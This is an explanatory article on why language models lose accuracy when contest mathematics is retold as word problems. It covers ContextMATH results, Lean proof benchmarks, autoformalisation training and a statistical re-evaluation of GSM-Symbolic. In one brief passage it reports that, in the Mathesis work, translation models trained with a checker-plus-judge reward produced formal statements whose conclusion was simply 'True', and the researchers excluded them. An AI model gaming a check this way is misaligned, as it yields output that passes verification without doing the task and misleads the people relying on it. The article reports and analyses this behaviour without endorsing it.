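# Why language models that solve abstract mathematics falter on word problems

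## What changes when a mathematical problem is told as a story?

A word problem presents a mathematical problem in everyday language, and the solver must extract the mathematics. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now score close to perfectly on some mathematics contests. In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from such contests as narratives and found that the same models did clearly worse. A related question is whether models trained to write proofs that software can verify keep their skill when they return to ordinary language. Both cases depend on how well a model can extract the mathematics from a story.

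*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* by Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) illustrates this work with a grade-school problem. The table gives their story, their two expressions for it, and a possible version in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check.

| Form | The problem | Work left for the solver |
|---|---|---|
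| Story | Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. How much does she earn? | Find the relation between pay and time, convert minutes to hours, calculate |
| Arithmetic | 12 × (50/60) | Calculate |
| Algebra | x × (y/60) | Put in the numbers, calculate |
| Lean | `example : (12 : ℚ) * (50 / 60) = 10` | Prove that the two sides are equal |

Only the story requires the solver to formulate the problem. The expression 12 × (50/60) already reflects that pay is rate times time and that 50 minutes is 50/60 of an hour, so a solver who starts there doesn't have to work out either. The Lean line also contains the answer, leaving only a proof that Lean's built-in arithmetic completes in one step. The ℚ is part of the formulation too, because it makes Lean treat the numbers as fractions. Without it, Lean would default to whole numbers, whose division drops the remainder, and 50/60 would come out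 as 0.

Solving a word problem takes four steps. The solver reads the story and picks out the quantities, formulates an expression, calculates its value, and states the result in the terms of the question, which here means that Weng earned $10. A solver who forgets to convert the minutes to hours writes 12 × 50 and correctly calculates $600. Another writes the right expression but makes a mistake in the division. Both get zero on a test that marks only the final number, which is why Cheng and colleagues object to such tests. They instead ask a model for only the expression in some runs, and for the value of a ready-made expression in others. Testing the steps separately matters because an error in either one makes the answer wrong. If a model formulates correctly 90% of the time and calculates correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets 81% of the answers right, but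 that score doesn't show which step needs attention.

### Three meanings of "formal"

Researchers use "formal" to mean three things, so the claim that models handle formal mathematics better than stories has three possible meanings.

Sometimes "formal" means bare symbols, as in 12 × (50/60). Telling such a problem as a story keeps the calculation the same, but the model must also read the text and work out what to calculate. These problems are usually elementary, and a model that solves the symbolic version but not the story has failed at something other than arithmetic.

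An abstract problem can also be written in ordinary language and notation, as long as it has no story. Cao and colleagues rewrote abstract contest problems as narratives, and the mathematics can be hard in either version. One problem comes from the 2025 AIME, an American invitational contest for school students. It concerns triples of positive integers, none larger than 3⁶ (729), whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷ (2,187), and it asks for the remainder when the number of such triples is divided by 1,000. In the Scenario Grounding version, the integers become the outputs of three components in an energy system, and 729 and 2,187 are given directly. In the Complexity Scaling version, the integers become the step counts of three drones, and the solver has to work out the limits. For example, the limit on each step count is a power of 3 that allows 250 steps but not 2,000, so it must be 729.

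Complexity Scaling therefore adds a small puzzle that a model must solve before it reaches the original problem, and the model can fail at the puzzle, the narrative or the underlying number theory. Single words can also change the mathematics. The drone story keeps the step counts "below" the threshold, whereas the original allows 729 itself, so a strictly literal reader would count fewer triples and reach a different answer.

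In its strictest sense, "formal" refers to statements and proofs written in code that a proof checker verifies. Most of this research uses a checker called Lean. A Lean statement lists hypotheses and a goal. A proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which turns the current state (the open goals and their hypotheses) into a new one, until no goals remain. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the result. A prover is a language model specialised for writing these proofs. When researchers test a prover on ordinary-language problems, they change the language of the question, the form of the answer and often the style of argument at once.

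An example from *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a human proof and a Lean proof can differ. Three natural numbers a, m and c add up to 12, and the task is to show that amc + am + mc + ac is at most 112. A person rewrites the expression as (a+1)(m+1)(c+1) − 13, sees that the product is largest when all three numbers are 4, and gets 125 − 13 = 112. The Lean proof uses the fact that no number exceeds 12 and has the software try the combinations, at most 2,197 of them. Enumeration works well with a computer but is much less useful to a model that has to argue in prose, so evidence about one meaning of "formal" is weak evidence about the other two.

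### Surface and structure

Within any of these settings, a problem can change in its surface (the wording, names, numbers and scenario) or in its structure (the mathematical relations that determine the solution). Each can change or stay the same, which gives four kinds of test.

| | Same structure | Changed structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Same surface** | Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. (12 × 50/60 = $10) | Weng earns $12 every 50 minutes and works for an hour. (12 × 60/50 = $14.40) |
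| **Changed surface** | A pump moves 12 litres an hour and runs for 50 minutes. How much water does it move? (10 litres) | One pump fills a tank in 3 hours and another fills it in 6. How long do they take together? (2 hours) |

Repeating the original problem provides little more than a baseline. A correct answer may reflect skill or contamination, meaning that the problem or a close copy was in the model's training data.

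The problem about a pump that runs for 50 minutes changes the story but keeps the mathematics the same. If the rewriting is faithful, a drop in accuracy suggests that the model has trouble reading the problem or formulating it mathematically. Scenario Grounding makes this kind of change. Complexity Scaling fits less neatly because it keeps the core of the problem but adds an inference.

The altered wage problem keeps Weng, the $12, the 50 minutes and the hour, but changes how they relate. A model trained on thousands of hourly-wage problems may well still give the original answer, $10. "Same surface" is only approximate here, because changing the relations in a story requires changing at least a word or two. A solver that relies on resemblance to earlier problems has trouble with both this problem and the pump problem, which puts familiar mathematics in an unfamiliar story.

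When a test changes both the wording of the problems and the underlying mathematics, it measures how broad a model's abilities are. Failures are then hard to interpret, because unfamiliar wording and unfamiliar mathematics explain them equally well. Many comparisons between kinds of problem change both. Domain shift is the general name for such a difference between the problems a model trained on and those in a test.

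### How models acquire mathematical skill

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across very large collections of documents, a stage called pretraining. Some developers then continue pretraining on mathematical material. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of language models in formal mathematics, mention Llemma, whose corpus combined mathematical papers, web pages and code. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model then learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes attempts and receives a reward for the good ones, usually based on an automatic check, which can compare the final number in a word problem with a known answer or run Lean on a proof.

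Training rewards whichever skill the check tests. Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, trained a model for autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematical language into code such as Lean. The model generates a group of candidate translations for each problem. A candidate earns one point if Lean accepts it as well-formed code and another if a separate language model judges that it keeps the meaning of the original. Training then makes the higher-scoring candidates in the group more likely.

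They need the separate judge because Lean cannot check whether a translation preserves the meaning of its source. Lean would accept 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as the line about Weng's wages, and nothing in the code could show that only one of them is about Weng. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) requires a correct translation both to pass the checker and to preserve the source's meaning. In practice, Yu and colleagues found two translation models, one of them their own, producing statements whose conclusion was simply "True", and had to exclude these from their results. A prover rewarded only for proving ready-made statements avoids this problem, but its reward also gives it no practice in formulating statements.

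Training on proofs may or may not help a model with word problems. The effect of training on one kind of problem on performance at another is called transfer, which is positive when the training helps and negative when it harms. Transfer is harder to measure because scores depend on how models are tested. Many models write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning before the answer, and a model can score very differently with and without it. Researchers also often allow several attempts and report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. In *MiniF2F*, Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) tested an early prover, GPT-f, on Lean versions of mostly school and contest problems. It proved 24.6% of them at pass@1 and 29.2% at pass@8. A prover's user can benefit from the extra attempts because Lean identifies any that work. A user with a word problem usually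 has no checker, so eight answers may be no help even if one is right.

### Why proof benchmarks contain little formulation

Most tests of provers start from a problem that someone has already formulated. Zheng and colleagues designed miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 statements, for a "formal-to-formal" task in which the model receives a statement in code and returns a proof in code. People wrote the statements by hand, which took someone with training about 15 minutes each. Word problems took more effort, and the team discarded those where formalising was most of the difficulty. This is reasonable for a test of proving, but it removes the problems that would show whether a model can formulate.

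The stories that did get through look quite different in code. In one example from *Beyond Theorem Proving*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), Hillary has eleven coins, all dimes and nickels, worth 75 cents, and the question is how many are nickels. The Lean version opens with two equations, dimes + nickels = 11 and 10 × dimes + 5 × nickels = 75. The solver doesn't need to know what a dime is worth, and the rest is routine algebra leading to 7 nickels. When the same researchers turned part of MATH-500, a set of competition problems in ordinary language, into a Lean benchmark, they left out geometry, counting and probability. They explain that the difficulty of those problems lies mainly in formalising them, and that most reduce to simple arithmetic afterwards. Before translating a miniF2F proof into Lean, Wang and colleagues delete the passages that model the real-world scenario, because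 the formal statement already includes that modelling.

Other benchmarks exclude stories through their choice of material. *ProofNet* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) draws its 371 items mainly from undergraduate pure mathematics textbooks and, according to Yu and colleagues, excludes word problems. *PutnamBench* (2024) takes its problems from an undergraduate competition and includes few in geometry and probability because the software libraries offer limited support for those subjects. *FormalProofBench* (2026) gives the model each of its 200 advanced problems in words, but also supplies the finished Lean statement.

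Many formal statements also give away the answer, as the line about Weng's $10 does. *PutnamBench* separates the answer from the theorem so that researchers can test a model with or without the answer. On the Lean version of MATH-500, Liu and colleagues found that the best system proved 47.55% of the problems when it had the answer, while the best result without it was 23.77%. Their systems were weak by today's standards, and the percentages have surely changed since, but the comparison shows how much easier a problem can become when its statement includes the answer.

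Scores fall similarly when the problem must first be translated from words into a formal statement. In *Mathesis*, the same prover proved 69.2% of the miniF2F test problems from human-written formal statements and 34.8% from the output of Herald, an automatic translator. The 69.2% is probably somewhat too high, because some of the human-written statements are easier than the problems they represent. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the benchmark's Lean statements with the problems in words and found mismatches in more than half, often because the Lean version was easier. They also tested the full process from words to proof. With their strongest pairing of translator and prover, Lean accepted a proof for 77.5% of the original test problems, but the score fell to 49.2% when they excluded proofs of drastically simplified problems.

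A few researchers have started to build benchmarks that include problems that are hard to translate into formal statements. Yu and colleagues assembled Gaokao-Formal from China's university entrance examination and deliberately kept problems with new definitions and tangled wording. Their full system, which combines a translator and a prover, solved 18.0% of it, compared with 64.3% of miniF2F. Some of that gap must come from harder mathematics, since the same prover solved only 13.7% when given human-written formal statements. The benchmark still consists entirely of proof problems, and only 4 of its 488 come from probability and combinatorics, where much of the difficulty lies in formulating the problem.

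## How much accuracy do models lose when an abstract problem becomes a word problem?

Cao and colleagues rewrote contest problems as stories and gave both forms to 61 models. GPT-5, which did best on the stories overall, solved 27 of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME in their original form. It solved 24 when they were rewritten as plain stories, and 20 when it also had to infer some of the conditions. Cao and colleagues call the benchmark ContextMATH in the paper and CORE-MATH in their abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference.

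### How ContextMATH turns a contest problem into a story

The problems come from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and from MATH-500, where the team kept only those at difficulty level 3 or above. OpenAI's o1-mini drafted the stories. For Scenario Grounding, it first had to pair every number, variable, shape and operation with something specific in the world. A variable x might become the initial number of barrels of oil, because "initial quantity" would be too vague. It then had to turn the rules into concrete terms as well. The function 2x + 3, for example, becomes a machine that doubles its input and adds a fixed calibration offset of 3. Finally, o1-mini wrote the story, which had to keep every number and condition, ask for the same value, and avoid mathematical words and symbols.

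Complexity Scaling makes the finished story problem harder. It can replace a number with a small puzzle, so that instead of mentioning 25 indicator lights, the story describes a set of lights with exactly 300 possible pairs (25 × 24 / 2 = 300). It can replace the constants in a formula with a few measurements from which the solver can work them out. It can also turn a symmetrical figure into a balanced design and describe only half of it. The team made no such versions of the MATH-500 problems because some, such as finding the value of (1 + 2i)(6 − 3i), are too simple to hide anything in.

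After o1-mini had checked and revised its own drafts, three people with advanced degrees in computer science and a background in competitive mathematics reviewed them. Each worked back from the story to an abstract problem and compared it with the original. They also tried the stories on GPT-5 and Gemini, and when these models failed, they looked for ambiguous wording that might explain it. This last check removes ambiguities that cause errors in GPT-5 and Gemini but can miss those that affect only other models, so the results may slightly favor GPT-5 and Gemini.

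The AIME problem about sums of cubes shows what each kind of rewriting does.

| | Original | Scenario Grounding | Complexity Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unknowns** | Positive integers a, b and c | Outputs of three components in an energy system | Step counts of three drones |
| **Limit** | At most 3⁶ | At most 729 units | Below a threshold that is a power of 3; 250 steps are acceptable, 2,000 are not |
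| **Condition** | a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷ | The outputs, cubed and added up, are divisible by 2,187 | The step counts, cubed and added up, are a multiple of some power of 3; 1,458 fails, 8,748 works |

About 387 million triples fall within the limit, but a solver can count by remainders instead of checking each one. Adding 729 to a number doesn't change the remainder when its cube is divided by 2,187, so the numbers from 1 to 729 cover each possible case exactly once. The number of qualifying triples is 885,735, and the answer to all three versions is its remainder on division by 1,000, which is 735.

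Someone who starts from the drone story must first work out both 729 and 2,187. The second number takes a little more work than the limit, 729, because the solver has to identify it as the only power of 3 that divides 8,748 (4 × 2,187) but not 1,458 (2 × 729). A solver who reads "below" strictly finds 873,422 triples and answers 422.

The plainer story changes the wording and also makes a hint about the solution harder to spot. The original writes the limits as 3⁶ and 3⁷, a strong hint that the solution depends on powers of 3. The energy-system story writes them as 729 and 2,187, so a solver who doesn't recognise these numbers as powers of 3 misses the hint. The drone story restores part of it by mentioning powers of 3 twice.

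### The losses across 61 models

The table shows the percentage accuracy of four of the models that Cao and colleagues tested. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Qwen3 is a family of models from Alibaba, and the number after the name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | AIME 2024, original | Scenario Grounding | Complexity Scaling | AIME 2025, original | Scenario Grounding | Complexity Scaling |
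|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 86.7 | 73.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.2 | 67.9 | 57.1 | 70.0 | 54.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.2 | 29.6 | 12.5 | 34.6 | 24.6 | 11.2 |

A high score on the original problems is no guarantee of a high score on the stories. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than GPT-5 on the 2024 originals and 13 points worse once they were plain stories. All 15 proprietary models did worse under Complexity Scaling than on the originals in both years. Under Scenario Grounding the only one to keep its score was Microsoft's Copilot, on the 2024 problems, and it had solved just 30% of them to begin with. (The proprietary group includes DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, because the team used it through an online service.)

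On average, the proprietary models lost 13 percentage points under Scenario Grounding and 20 under Complexity Scaling. For the 46 open-source models, the paper gives average losses of 13 and 34 points. These numbers are easy to misread because the paper's introduction writes the averages with a percent sign, while the brackets in its results tables contain relative changes. For example, GPT-5 fell from 90.0% to 66.7%, a loss of 23.3 points, but the table lists this as 26% because 23.3 is 26% of 90.

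The figure of 34 also looks too high. Complexity Scaling exists only for the AIME problems, and on those the open-source models' scores fall by about 22 points on average. Including the original MATH-500 problems in the starting average gives a figure near 34, but those problems are easier and have no Complexity Scaling version. On the AIME problems alone, the open-source models lose about as many points as the proprietary ones, though they start with lower scores.

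The team ran each proprietary model once per problem and each open-source model 16 times. With 30 problems in a set, one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points of a proprietary model's score, so small gaps may be luck. To check whether one unlucky set of stories had caused the drop in accuracy, the team wrote two more Scenario Grounding sets for AIME 2024 and tested the proprietary models on them. GPT-5 averaged 82.2% over the three sets, compared with 83.3% on the first, while GPT-4.1-mini averaged 34.4%, compared with 26.7%. Averaged over all three sets, 14 of the 15 models still scored lower than on the original problems, so the choice of stories affects scores somewhat but doesn't account for the drop.

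### What model size changes

Larger models lose a smaller share of their accuracy, most clearly under Complexity Scaling. On AIME 2024, Complexity Scaling reduced Qwen3-1.7B's score by 73%, the 4B model's by 51%, the 8B's by 42%, the 14B's by 36% and the 32B's by 30%. The drop in points shrinks less with size, from 34 for the 1.7B model to 24 for the 32B. Points are misleading when the original score is very low, as with the smallest Qwen3 model, which lost only 7.5 points from an original score of 7.9.

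Model size makes less difference on plain stories. On MATH-500, a much bigger set than either AIME, the loss falls from 17 points for Qwen3-1.7B to 10 for the 8B model, but only to 9 for the 32B. On AIME 2025 there is no steady trend. The 14B model lost 24 points, while the 8B and 32B each lost 16. If larger models were mainly better at reading stories, size should help on plain stories too. The results fit better with larger models being better at the small puzzles that Complexity Scaling adds, though results from one model family aren't enough to be sure.

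A small model can also perform much better on abstract problems than on stories. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, which its developers trained heavily on mathematics, solved 62.5% of the original AIME 2024 problems, 16 percentage points more than Qwen3-1.7B. Its lead fell to 5 points on plain stories and 2 points under Complexity Scaling.

### How much of the loss comes from the story itself

The Complexity Scaling losses can't be attributed to the story alone, because the prompt for these versions also instructs o1-mini to make the problems harder, partly by adding plausible but irrelevant details such as a drone's battery capacity or the colour of the packages it delivers. Even a model that has no trouble with stories can therefore lose accuracy because of the added puzzles and distractions.

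Scenario Grounding comes much closer to changing only a problem's form, so 13 points is the better estimate of how much accuracy models lose when a problem becomes a story. But avoiding mathematical vocabulary can make a problem less precise. Another AIME problem has two rectangles, ABCD and EFGH, with D, E, C and F on one line, AB = 107 and EF = 184. The sides on the line are therefore CD and EF. In the story version, the rectangles are platforms 107 and 184 metres long, with front, back, left and right corners. The side on the line runs from back to front on the first platform and from left to right on the second, but it has to be the platform's length in both cases. A reader who takes "long" to mean the same direction on both platforms puts the wrong side of the second one on the line, as DeepSeek-R1 did.

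That makes it hard to treat the 13 points as a precise measurement. On a test of 30 problems, 13 points is about four problems, so a few flawed stories could change the result.

### Why the same models do so well on school word problems

Results on school mathematics are very different. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) gave 287 word problems to five OpenAI models, five times each, and marked the answers by hand. They classed 213 of the problems as standard, meaning that the real-world setting doesn't affect the answer and the solver only has to pick the right arithmetic operations and apply them to the numbers in the text. o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model in the first half of 2025, solved all 213 in all five attempts.

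Their collection included 20 problems from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, on which students had averaged 41%. Because the PISA problems are public and could have been in the models' training data, the team wrote 20 more with the same mathematics in a new setting. o3 got all of those right as well. GPT-5, which they added after its release in August 2025, did about as well as o3 on the school problems.

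Cao and colleagues also tested o3. It solved 76.7% of the AIME 2025 problems in their original form, 70.0% as plain stories and 60.0% under Complexity Scaling. On AIME 2024, its accuracy fell by 13 points when the problems became plain stories. o3 lost accuracy on these contest problems even though it had solved every standard school problem in the tests by Strohmaier and colleagues. Those tests included no abstract versions for comparison, but a perfect score on the stories rules out a loss of accuracy.

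Difficulty probably explains part of the contrast. The hardest standard problems in most such tests come from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In ContextMATH, too, the loss tends to grow as the mathematics gets harder. Under Scenario Grounding, Qwen3-32B lost 9 points on MATH-500, 13 on AIME 2024 and 16 on AIME 2025. This may be because contest problems have more interdependent conditions, so a small misreading causes more errors.

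The stories in ContextMATH are also longer, averaging 133 words under Scenario Grounding and 176 under Complexity Scaling, while a GSM8K problem about two people's pay rises has 33. Length can lower accuracy even when the arithmetic is easy. Strohmaier and colleagues cite a version of GSM8K with long descriptions of irrelevant context, on which GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from about 93% to about 80%. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, though, and newer models may do better.

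School word problems are also more familiar to models than contest problems rewritten as stories. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and 146 of the 213 studies in the same review used it, so some contamination is likely. Even a new school problem follows textbook conventions, with standard calculations for pay rises, shared sweets and average speeds. There is no standard calculation for a story that involves cubing the step counts of three drones, and a model has probably seen that kind of mathematics almost entirely in abstract form.

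A result from outside mathematics supports this. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) tested whether models could work out which person a description refers to from how people are related. The models averaged 95.1% in English and 79.7% in abstract notation, which is evidence against the idea that ordinary language is generally harder for models than notation. The task is very different from contest mathematics, so the result is little guide to the size of any effect there. No study has yet varied difficulty, length and familiarity separately, so their shares of the ContextMATH loss remain unknown.

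### When the setting affects the answer

A model that scores perfectly on standard word problems can still fail when the answer depends on the everyday setting. Strohmaier and colleagues also used 39 classic problems from research on how children make sense of mathematics, and a solver who ignores the setting will get nearly all of them wrong. In one, Steve buys 4 planks of 2.5 metres each and wants to know how many 1-metre planks he can cut from them. Dividing the total of 10 metres by 1 gives 10, but each plank yields only two 1-metre planks, so the answer is 8. Other problems have no sensible answer, such as one asking for the age of a captain with 26 sheep and 10 goats on his ship. o3 and GPT-5 gave acceptable answers to about 80% of this set. Across all the nonsensical problems in the test, o3 calculated an answer anyway 29% of the time.

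The models' scores don't establish the researchers' conclusion that language models go straight from the text to a solution without forming a picture of the situation. On problems that require real-world knowledge, such as the one about the planks, o3's answers reflected the setting 85% of the time, which is hard to explain if the model never takes it into account. A model could also detect that a question is odd and still answer it on the assumption that the person asking wants a number.

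By this classification, ContextMATH consists of standard problems with very hard mathematics. The energy system and the drones don't affect the mathematics, so knowing a lot about drones gives no advantage. A model's score therefore measures how well it can find mathematics deliberately put into a story. Finding the mathematics in a real situation is a different task, and tests of optimisation come closer to it.

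### Optimisation problems that start out as prose

In an optimisation problem, a company might describe its warehouses, customers and shipping costs and ask for the cheapest delivery plan. Someone has to turn this description into decision variables, a quantity to minimise or maximise, and a list of constraints. In *OptiMind*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models write this formulation as Python code that calls a separate program, the solver, to find the best plan. The solver does the heavy calculation, so the score mostly reflects how well the model formulated the problem.

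In one of their examples, some regions have more medicine than they need and others have too little, and the task is to even out the supply at the lowest cost. GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, ruled out sending medicine from one region with a surplus to another because it reasoned that this could only add to the cost. But if shipping from A to B costs 10, from A to C costs 2, and from C to B costs 3, the route through C is cheaper, even if C already has a surplus. The arithmetic is simple, but checking it would not have revealed the model's mistake.

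GPT-5 scored about 83% on a corrected version of the IndustryOR benchmark, and about 90% on corrected versions of Mamo-Complex and OptMATH, when given five rounds in which it could see the solver's output and revise its code. Zhang and colleagues had experts in the field review the original benchmarks and found that 50% of the problems in IndustryOR, 51% in Mamo-Complex and 41% in OptMATH needed correction or clarification. Some lacked necessary data, and others had wrong reference answers. With no change to the model, GPT-OSS-20B scored between 40% and 60% on the original versions and between 70% and 90% on the corrected ones, so many of its apparent mistakes on the originals were due to errors in the tests.

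Real industrial problems are far larger. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes MIPLIB-NL, a benchmark for which experts wrote ordinary-language descriptions of 223 optimisation models from industry, with between a thousand and a million variables. Language models fine-tuned for this kind of work solved between 0% and 5.5% of the problems. *OptSkills* (2026) explains that each description corresponds to one original mathematical model, so MIPLIB-NL contains matched pairs of prose and mathematics. These pairs don't yield a figure comparable to the 13 points, however, because the mathematical half is meant for a solver, not a language model. The size of the problems could also account for most of the failures, since writing out thousands of constraints correctly is hard even when the prose is clear.

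Newer models' scores on prose problems vary widely from task to task. *BBOWP-Bench* (2026) covers word problems in black-box optimisation, where the solver can only try out settings and see how well they do. It tests GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both newer than GPT-5, and two smaller models. On a scale from 0 to 1, all four scored 0 on one task and at least 0.99 on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.99 on a task where GPT-5.2 scored 0.47, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on others. Without abstract versions of the same tasks, these scores can't show whether the prose caused any of the failures. Nobody appears to have published ContextMATH results for a model newer than GPT-5, so the losses of 13 and 20 points describe models released up to August 2025, and those of current models could be considerably smaller.

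## How much of the measured loss could come from the tests themselves?

The 13-point loss on plain stories is the difference between two scores, and it measures the effect of the story only if the two sets of problems differ in nothing else. Chance, mistakes in the rewritten problems, or training data that contained the originals can also produce such a gap. Researchers have already debated these explanations for GSM-Symbolic, an older benchmark of school problems, and much of what they learned applies to ContextMATH.

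### The GSM-Symbolic experiment

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 word problems from GSM8K into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables. Each variable had a range, and the templates included conditions, for example that a division must come out whole. Filling in each template 50 times gave 5,000 new problems, in 50 sets of 100, with the same structure as the originals. Both the originals and the variants are stories, so the experiment tests none of the three meanings of "formal".

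The team gave these problems to 25 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, with eight worked examples in each prompt. Twenty-one of the models scored higher on the original problems than was typical of their 50 scores on the variants. Scores stayed close to the original when only the names changed and fell further when the numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also hypothesized more broadly that current language models can't reason logically and instead reproduce solution steps from their training data.

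They also found it striking that a model's score varied so much from set to set, by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Chance alone can produce a spread that wide. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on a set of 100 problems has a standard deviation of 4 points, and its best and worst scores across 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart.

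### The 2026 re-evaluation

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the 25 models again, all of them open. Their main concern was that 50 variants of one problem aren't 50 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that finds one variant hard will probably find the others hard too. They used a generalised linear mixed model, a type of regression that gives every template its own baseline:

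log(p / (1 − p)) = a + u + b × variant

Here p is the chance that a language model solves a given problem, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The term a is the overall level, and u is how much easier or harder the problem's template is than average. "Variant" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, so b is the effect of being a new version after accounting for the template's difficulty. Raising e to the power b gives an odds ratio. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the ratio was 0.23, so if it had a 50% chance of solving an original problem, it would have a 19% chance of solving a variant.

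To find out how much the result depended on the choice of templates, the team refitted the equation 2,000 times for each model, each time using 100 templates drawn at random with repeats allowed. They called an effect significant if fewer than 2.5% of the usable fits gave it the opposite sign, which corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

Only 8 of the 20 models changed significantly. With 20 tests, about one should pass the significance threshold by chance even if no model really changed. After a standard correction for this, only phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

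The other models may still have lost accuracy. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants, and the average loss was about 5 points. Each model answered the 100 originals only once, and adding more variants can't make that baseline more precise. Llama-3-8B-Instruct missed the threshold with a loss of 7.1 points, even though Mathstral-7B passed it with a smaller loss of 6.9. Most likely, there was a modest average loss, but the test is too small to confirm it for each model.

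Scores fell in 19 of 20 cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all the models answered the same 100 original problems. If those were slightly easier than the variants, all the scores would fall together.

The re-evaluation also contains a result that supports Mirzadeh and colleagues. Gemma-2-27B-it, one of the strongest of the 20 models, got all 51 versions right or all 51 wrong on 56 of the 100 templates. On the other 44, it solved some versions and failed others, although they required the same steps. This inconsistency is odd for a solver with a reliable method, regardless of how its average score changed.

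### Larger numbers and different prompts

The variants were harder in one respect, as they tended to use larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had chosen number ranges close to those in GSM8K and reported no significant increase, but Długosz and colleagues extracted the whole numbers from both sets and found a clear upward shift. The share of numbers below a given size differs between the two sets by up to 12 percentage points.

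They then scored each problem by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. A problem containing 15 and 21 scores 2.5, and one with 150 and 210 scores 4.5, so each extra digit adds one. They added this score to the equation for the eight models with a significant loss. Higher scores went with more errors in four of them. With the score included, the effect of being a variant was no longer significant in four models, three of which were among those that made more errors on higher-scoring problems.

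However, a result can lose statistical significance after only a small change. Gemma-2b's odds ratio did so by moving from 0.42 to 0.49. Phi-3.5-mini's moved further towards 1 (no effect), from 0.33 to 0.59. All eight ratios stayed below 1, so larger numbers probably explain only part of the loss.

Memorised answers could also explain why changing the names did so little harm. A new name changes neither the arithmetic nor the answer, so a model that had memorised the answer would still be right. New numbers would hurt more than new names under either explanation, so comparing the two changes can't separate the explanations.

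The original prompt could also have caused some of the measured loss, since its worked examples appear in many places and models may have learned to respond to that exact format. Długosz and colleagues therefore gave the eight models the same problems with four other kinds of worked example. In two of these, the model writes a short Python program and the computer does the arithmetic.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Average change from originals to variants (points) | Models with a significant change |
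|---|---|---|
| Standard GSM8K solutions | −9.2 | 8 |
| Reworded solutions | −4.0 | 2 |
| Reworded, with sections for the given quantities, the goal and the solution | −3.2 | 1 |
| Python program | +0.4 | 1 |
| Python program with the same three sections | −1.3 | 0 |

The clearest case is phi-2. Its loss persisted with both kinds of reworded solution. When it wrote programs, the loss disappeared and its accuracy on the variants rose from 39.7% to between 64% and 67%. It could evidently formulate many of these problems but got the arithmetic wrong. Gemma-2b lost 10 points with the reworded solutions but nothing when the prompt made it list the quantities first, which suggests it had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. This is weak evidence, though, because Gemma-2b solved fewer than a quarter of the problems under any prompt.

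Some of the shrinkage in the table was to be expected, because the team retested only models that had shown a significant loss, and models picked for a large loss in one run tend to show a smaller one in the next. With the reworded solutions, however, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the variants dropped from 47% to 17%, and many of its answers were empty. Its lack of a significant variant effect means little, because it had mostly stopped answering. Changing the worked examples lowered its accuracy by about 31 points, four times as much as changing the names and numbers in the problems.

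The re-evaluation covers models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, none newer than 2024. It leaves out the OpenAI models in the original study and the harder versions of the benchmark with extra steps or irrelevant details. It therefore weakens a general claim about language models in 2024 but provides no evidence about the models in use now.

### How much of the ContextMATH loss could be chance

The AIME sets in ContextMATH are smaller still, with 30 problems each. GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem and solved 27 of the 30 originals in each year, so its losses amount to a few problems.

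| GPT-5 on ContextMATH | Solved as a story | Net loss | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, plain stories | 25 (83.3%) | 2 | 0.5 |
| AIME 2024, hidden conditions | 24 (80.0%) | 3 | 0.25 |
| AIME 2025, plain stories | 24 (80.0%) | 3 | 0.25 |
| AIME 2025, hidden conditions | 20 (66.7%) | 7 | 0.016 |

The p-values come from a two-sided sign test, which uses only the problems where the result changed. If the story made no difference, each of those problems would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Two losses and no gains then give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5, and seven losses and no gains give 2 × (1/2)⁷ = 0.016. These p-values are the lowest possible for net losses of two and seven, because they assume that no problem moved the other way. If GPT-5 had lost nine problems and gained two, the net loss would still be seven, but p would be 0.065.

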